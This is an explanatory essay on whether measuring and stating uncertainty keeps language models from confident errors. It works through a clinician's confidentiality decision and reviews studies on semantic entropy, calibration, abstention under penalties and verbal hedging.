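A clinical guideline can serve as a fact or as a principle. In the case against the oncologist, the fact is that a certain guideline recommends a certain drug, and the principle is that doctors should discuss what guidelines recommend. But a model might also treat the guideline itself as the rule. To find out whether the model needs the fact or the principle, a researcher could give it four versions of the man's question that include the current guideline, the principle, both, or neither. If the model drops its accusation when given only the guideline, it was probably missing a fact. If it drops the accusation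 only when the principle is added as well, it had been judging the oncologist by some other standard, and searching for newer guidelines would not have corrected the verdict.

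## Whether measuring uncertainty prevents confident errors

Sometimes no search can settle the fact, for example because the clinic never recorded its base rate or no guideline covers the case. A model can still report how uncertain it is, and on the uncertainty view this should prevent many confident errors. For this to work, the measure of uncertainty must rise when the model is likely to be wrong, and a model, a program or a person must act differently when it is high.

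### What the methods measure

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) sort the most widely used methods for measuring uncertainty into families. The simplest is *stated confidence*, where the model answers a question and also gives the chance that its answer is right, such as 80%.

A second family measures *agreement among repeated samples*. Someone puts the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and checks how much the answers differ. One measure, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning. In its simplest form, if *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

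*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

If the model gives the clinic's base rate as 1% ten times out of ten, *H* is 0. If it outputs 1% seven times and 3% three times, *H* is 0.88. An even split between the two answers gives the maximum of 1.

The third family uses *token probabilities*. Before writing each token, or piece of text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of that exact wording. This can be low even when the model strongly favors one answer, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Hybrid methods try to correct for this by combining token probabilities with agreement in meaning.

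Token probabilities are especially misleading once a model has written out its reasoning. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to compare them with stated confidence, but noticed that a model which has just written "therefore the answer should be C" is almost bound to give "C" a high probability. The same would happen with a moral verdict. If a model has just argued that the patient's risk is 90% and the threshold is 20%, it will give "warn" a high probability whether or not the 90% is right. A useful measurement has to be about the premise, and should preferably be taken before the model writes its argument.

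### Doubt about a fact and doubt about a principle

Suppose the clinician asks a model ten times whether to break the confidence, and it advises silence six times and a warning four times. This split could arise in two ways. The model's estimates of the risk may fall on both sides of her 20% threshold. Or it may estimate 8.3% every time but sometimes apply her principle and sometimes that of her more fearful colleague, who would give a warning at a 5% risk.

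She can find out whether the model is uncertain about the risk or the principle by asking again with one of them stated in the question. If she states her principle and the answers still disagree, the model is probably uncertain about the risk. If she states the risk instead and they still disagree, it is probably uncertain about which principle to apply. The answers may disagree in both versions, since a model can be uncertain about both.

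A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. One that learned the 2024 bladder cancer guideline thoroughly could recommend considering sacituzumab govitecan in all ten answers. The entropy would be zero even though the answers relied on an outdated premise. Asking several models helps only if they don't share the mistake, and models trained on much of the same text may often share it.

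Goloburda and colleagues tested how well a single uncertainty score works for different kinds of uncertainty in factual questions. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another had several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and the third left out so much that the model should ask what the user meant. They ran 16 methods of measuring uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and used each method's scores to decide which answers to discard. A method is rated 1 if this works as well as knowing which answers are wrong, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random.

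| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wording | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 methods did worse when missing knowledge wasn't the only source of doubt. Stated confidence was among the best on questions with one right answer and the worst on those with several. A moral question with several defensible principles resembles the second kind, so a score that works on trivia may work badly there, though the study didn't test this.

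How a model should respond to doubt depends on where the doubt comes from. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for models that act over many steps, points out that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, whereas a missing fact calls for a search or for handing the decision to someone else. A single uncertainty score can't show which of these is needed. If the doubt is about a principle, searching won't help, because no database contains the clinician's view of how bad a breach is. The model has to ask her or give the verdict under each principle.

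### When doubt changes the verdict

It seems obvious that a model should be more cautious when it is unsure. Under the clinician's principle, this is often false.

Suppose that her patient's risk is either 5% or 45%, depending on something in his history that she hasn't checked, and that she considers the two equally likely. The injury still counts for 100 units of harm and the breach for 20. Her average estimate is

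0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%,

which is above her 20% threshold. Compared with silence, warning now has an expected gain of

0.25 × 100 − 20 = 5 units.

She would get the same 5 units if she knew for certain that the risk was 25%, because her principle weighs expected harm, which depends only on the average risk. So if the model adds "but I am very unsure" to its 25% estimate, she has no new reason to change her mind about warning now.

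What the doubt does give her is a reason to check. If she learns that the risk is 5%, she will keep quiet and gain nothing relative to silence. If she learns that it is 45%, she will warn and gain 45 − 20 = 25 units. Before she looks, her expected gain is therefore

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 units.

This is 7.5 units more than she gets by warning at once, so she should check first only if the delay adds less than 7.5 units of danger. If it adds 10, she should warn at once, however unsure she is.

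Checking is worthwhile only when some possible result would change what she does, however uncertain she is. If the risk is either 22% or 28%, the average is still 25%, but she would warn in either case, so finding out which figure is right gains her nothing.

An unreliable check is worth less, and can be worth nothing. Suppose that the patient's previous clinic can tell her whether his risk is 5% or 45%, but is right only 80% of the time. After a report of high risk, her estimate should be

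0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 5% = 37%,

and after a report of low risk it should be 13%. She would warn after the first and keep quiet after the second, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 17 = 8.5 units. The call is now worth 3.5. If the clinic is right only 60% of the time, the two estimates are 29% and 21%. Both are above her threshold, so she may as well not call.

Doubt can also change the conclusion by correcting the average risk estimate. Suppose a model estimates the risk at 30% and recommends breaching confidentiality. When she asks how sure it is, it gives an even chance that its figure comes from the wrong kind of clinic, in which case the risk is 5%. The average then falls to 17.5%, and her principle favours silence.

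So under a principle that weighs expected harm, expressing doubt helps only if it corrects the average or leads to checking or abstention. But if the model abstains and she keeps quiet as a result, she gives up the 5 units she could have expected from warning, so abstaining isn't always safe. It is better when it makes her check, when it passes the question to someone who knows more, or when the model's estimate was too high.

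Under other principles, the verdict depends more directly on how sure someone is. Another clinician might hold that she may break a confidence only if she is at least 90% sure that the risk exceeds 20%. In the example she is only 50% sure, so she should keep quiet. If she knows that the risk is 25%, she should warn. The average risk is 25% in both cases, but the verdict is different. Choosing 90% is itself a moral decision, as Rudner argued about standards of evidence.

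### How far stated confidence can be trusted

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publicly registering their planned analyses. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap varied widely between types of question. The table gives averages across the eleven models for four of the sets, calculated from the published results for each model.

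| Questions | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Law school logic problems | 84% | 59% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% |

Accuracy varied by 37 points, but confidence varied by only 10. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people. One cause is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does.

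These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, called LifeEval. Each question gives an American's sex and an age they have reached, and the model guesses their age at death. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US Social Security life tables. A narrower margin makes the question harder without changing its subject.

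When a guess had to be within one year, the models estimated a 34.2% chance of being right on average, but the actual chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they estimated 80.5%, and the actual chance was 92.0%. If they misjudged a patient's risk in the same way, the first error would put their estimate above the clinician's 20% threshold when the actual risk was below it. But LifeEval tests how well models estimate the chance that their own guesses are right, and they might be less biased about someone else's behaviour.

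On LifeEval, the five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 barely lowered its confidence as the questions got harder. Some of the reasoning models may simply have memorised the life tables. An automatic judge found strong signs of memorisation in about half of o3's answers and 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers. Yet Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also well calibrated, with 53.1% confidence and a score of 54.5%.

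On the logic problems, the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a stated confidence of 81% but got 42% right. So good calibration on one kind of question gives little reason to trust a model's confidence on another. In OpenEstimate, too, wider ranges reliably went with larger errors in health but not in jobs or finance. A developer who wants a model to indicate when its answers about medical law are uncertain would need to test it on medical law.

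Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each premise can give the wrong confidence in a verdict that rests on several of them. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to complete two steps, each of which succeeds half the time depending on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, the task never succeeds. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the two gives 25%, which is wrong both times.

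Accurate confidence in each premise of an argument isn't enough to determine how much to trust the conclusion, because that also depends on whether the premises tend to be false together. If an argument has three premises, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 51% if they are independent, 80% if they are always true or false together, and 40% if no two are ever false at once. Premises that a model learned from the same old guideline will tend to be false together.

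Lin and colleagues also examined records of four models working on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task.

### Whether models act on their doubt

An accurate confidence figure doesn't prevent errors if the model answers the same way regardless. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose *λ* points, and "abstain" would score 0. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule to discourage guessing, but here the model is told only the penalty and has to work out the confidence threshold itself. It should answer only if it is at least 50% sure when *λ* is 1, 91% when *λ* is 10, and 99% when *λ*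 is 100.

Wang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, varying the penalty from 0 to 100 on grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence barely changed. On the hardest set, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 stated an average confidence of 76%. At penalties of 10 or more, only 12% of its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence.

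The basic instructions asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to give one. But when Wang and colleagues told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough, it made almost no difference. Models can decline to answer, since some of those in Artificial Analysis's tests declined more than a fifth of the questions. They don't seem to decline more often when a mistake would be more serious, though.

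Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. The table shows the effect for three models on the hardest questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + *λ*, so a model that is always wrong scores close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the rule decides |
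|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The rule helped all ten models, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the confidence figures contain useful information. The evidence from these questions is weak. All ten models still scored below zero, and each would have scored exactly zero by declining every question. GPT-5 nano gained so much mainly because its low confidence caused the rule to discard nearly all its answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because it gave very high confidence to wrong answers. The evidence is better on the graduate science questions, where, averaged over all the penalties, all ten models improved under the rule and nine had positive scores.

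All these questions have an answer key, and Wang and colleagues warn that models may behave differently where right and wrong are less clear. The number a model states may also not be its real estimate, and its decision to answer may fit some internal confidence that it doesn't report. Someone who relies on the stated number would still have the same practical problem.

If the finding extends to moral advice, telling a model that a false accusation could end a doctor's career may do little to make it more careful. A safer design would have the model report only the patient's risk and its doubt about that figure, and have an ordinary program apply the clinician's threshold. An answer such as "I am 80% sure you should warn" is less useful because it mixes doubt about the risk with doubt about the clinician's principle.

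### Noticing that a fact is missing

A model can report doubt about a premise only if it detects that the verdict depends on that premise. Kilov and colleagues tested this in moral cases by asking six models and a group of lay people five questions about each case, including what further information might bear on the judgement. Other lay people, nearly 600 in each of two experiments, then compared the answers in pairs.

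On twelve cases from published research, the raters preferred the answers of DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to those of the lay people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 did about as well as the lay people. Kilov and colleagues then wrote twelve new cases that buried the relevant details among irrelevant ones. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the lay people at identifying missing information in the new cases. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people either.

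The models' advantage on the published cases was small. The statistical estimates imply that raters would prefer one of the four better models to the lay people about 54% or 55% of the time. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best human answer for each case. But the task was easier than giving real advice in one important way, because they explicitly asked every model what other information it would need. A model that can identify missing facts when asked may otherwise give a verdict without mentioning them. The raters judged which list of missing facts seemed better, but nobody checked whether those facts would have changed the verdict.

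These models are old, and the published cases may have been in their training data. The drop on new cases is still a good reason to test newer models on unfamiliar stories, preferably by leaving out one decisive fact and checking whether the response includes an unprompted request for it.

### Putting doubt into words

Even when a model has a good estimate, it may not express it accurately in words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates for events such as floods, cancer or a severe drug reaction. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, measured whether the phrases rose and fell with the numbers and penalised models for leaving phrases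 unused.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its choices were close to the ranges that experts assign to the same words. Most of the other models were much smaller and did much worse. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. Models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were. Giving them the summary figures, instead of having them calculate the figures from the list, didn't raise the scores.

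The certainty result probably exaggerates the problem. Near the middle of the scale, the standard deviation of the simulated estimates ranged only from about 1.6 to 7 percentage points. A sensible speaker wouldn't call a prediction of 45%, give or take 7, "completely uncertain", and so would also leave some of the phrases unused. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the choices against the variance of the predictions instead of their original measure, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

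GPT-5.4 also chose the same phrases every time it was given the same numbers, so repeated sampling would have shown no disagreement, even on the certainty task, where it did badly.

Words work poorly for decisions that depend on a threshold, even when a model uses them well. The simulated risks came in ten levels (5%, 15%, 25% and so on), but there were only seven phrases, so some levels had to share one. If "unlikely" covers both 15% and 25%, the clinician can't tell whether the risk is above or below 20%.

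A reader might catch a bad premise if the model stated it less confidently. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one explanation each of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. They had planted an error in most of the explanations and varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Readers reported errors in 69.0% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those that skipped an important step. For sound explanations, the figure was 15.5%.

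Readers reported an error 50.4% of the time when the explanation's tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These figures appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found that tone had the strongest effect on skipped steps, which are already the hardest errors to notice. Tone barely affected how much readers agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system.

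Hedging may make people read a little more critically, but it doesn't seem to make them rely less on the answer. It also doesn't show them what to check. A clinician who reads "The risk may perhaps be high" has nothing specific to check, but could check the base rate if the answer stated which rate would change the advice. Park and colleagues varied only single words and phrases, so whether readers would act on such a statement is still untested.
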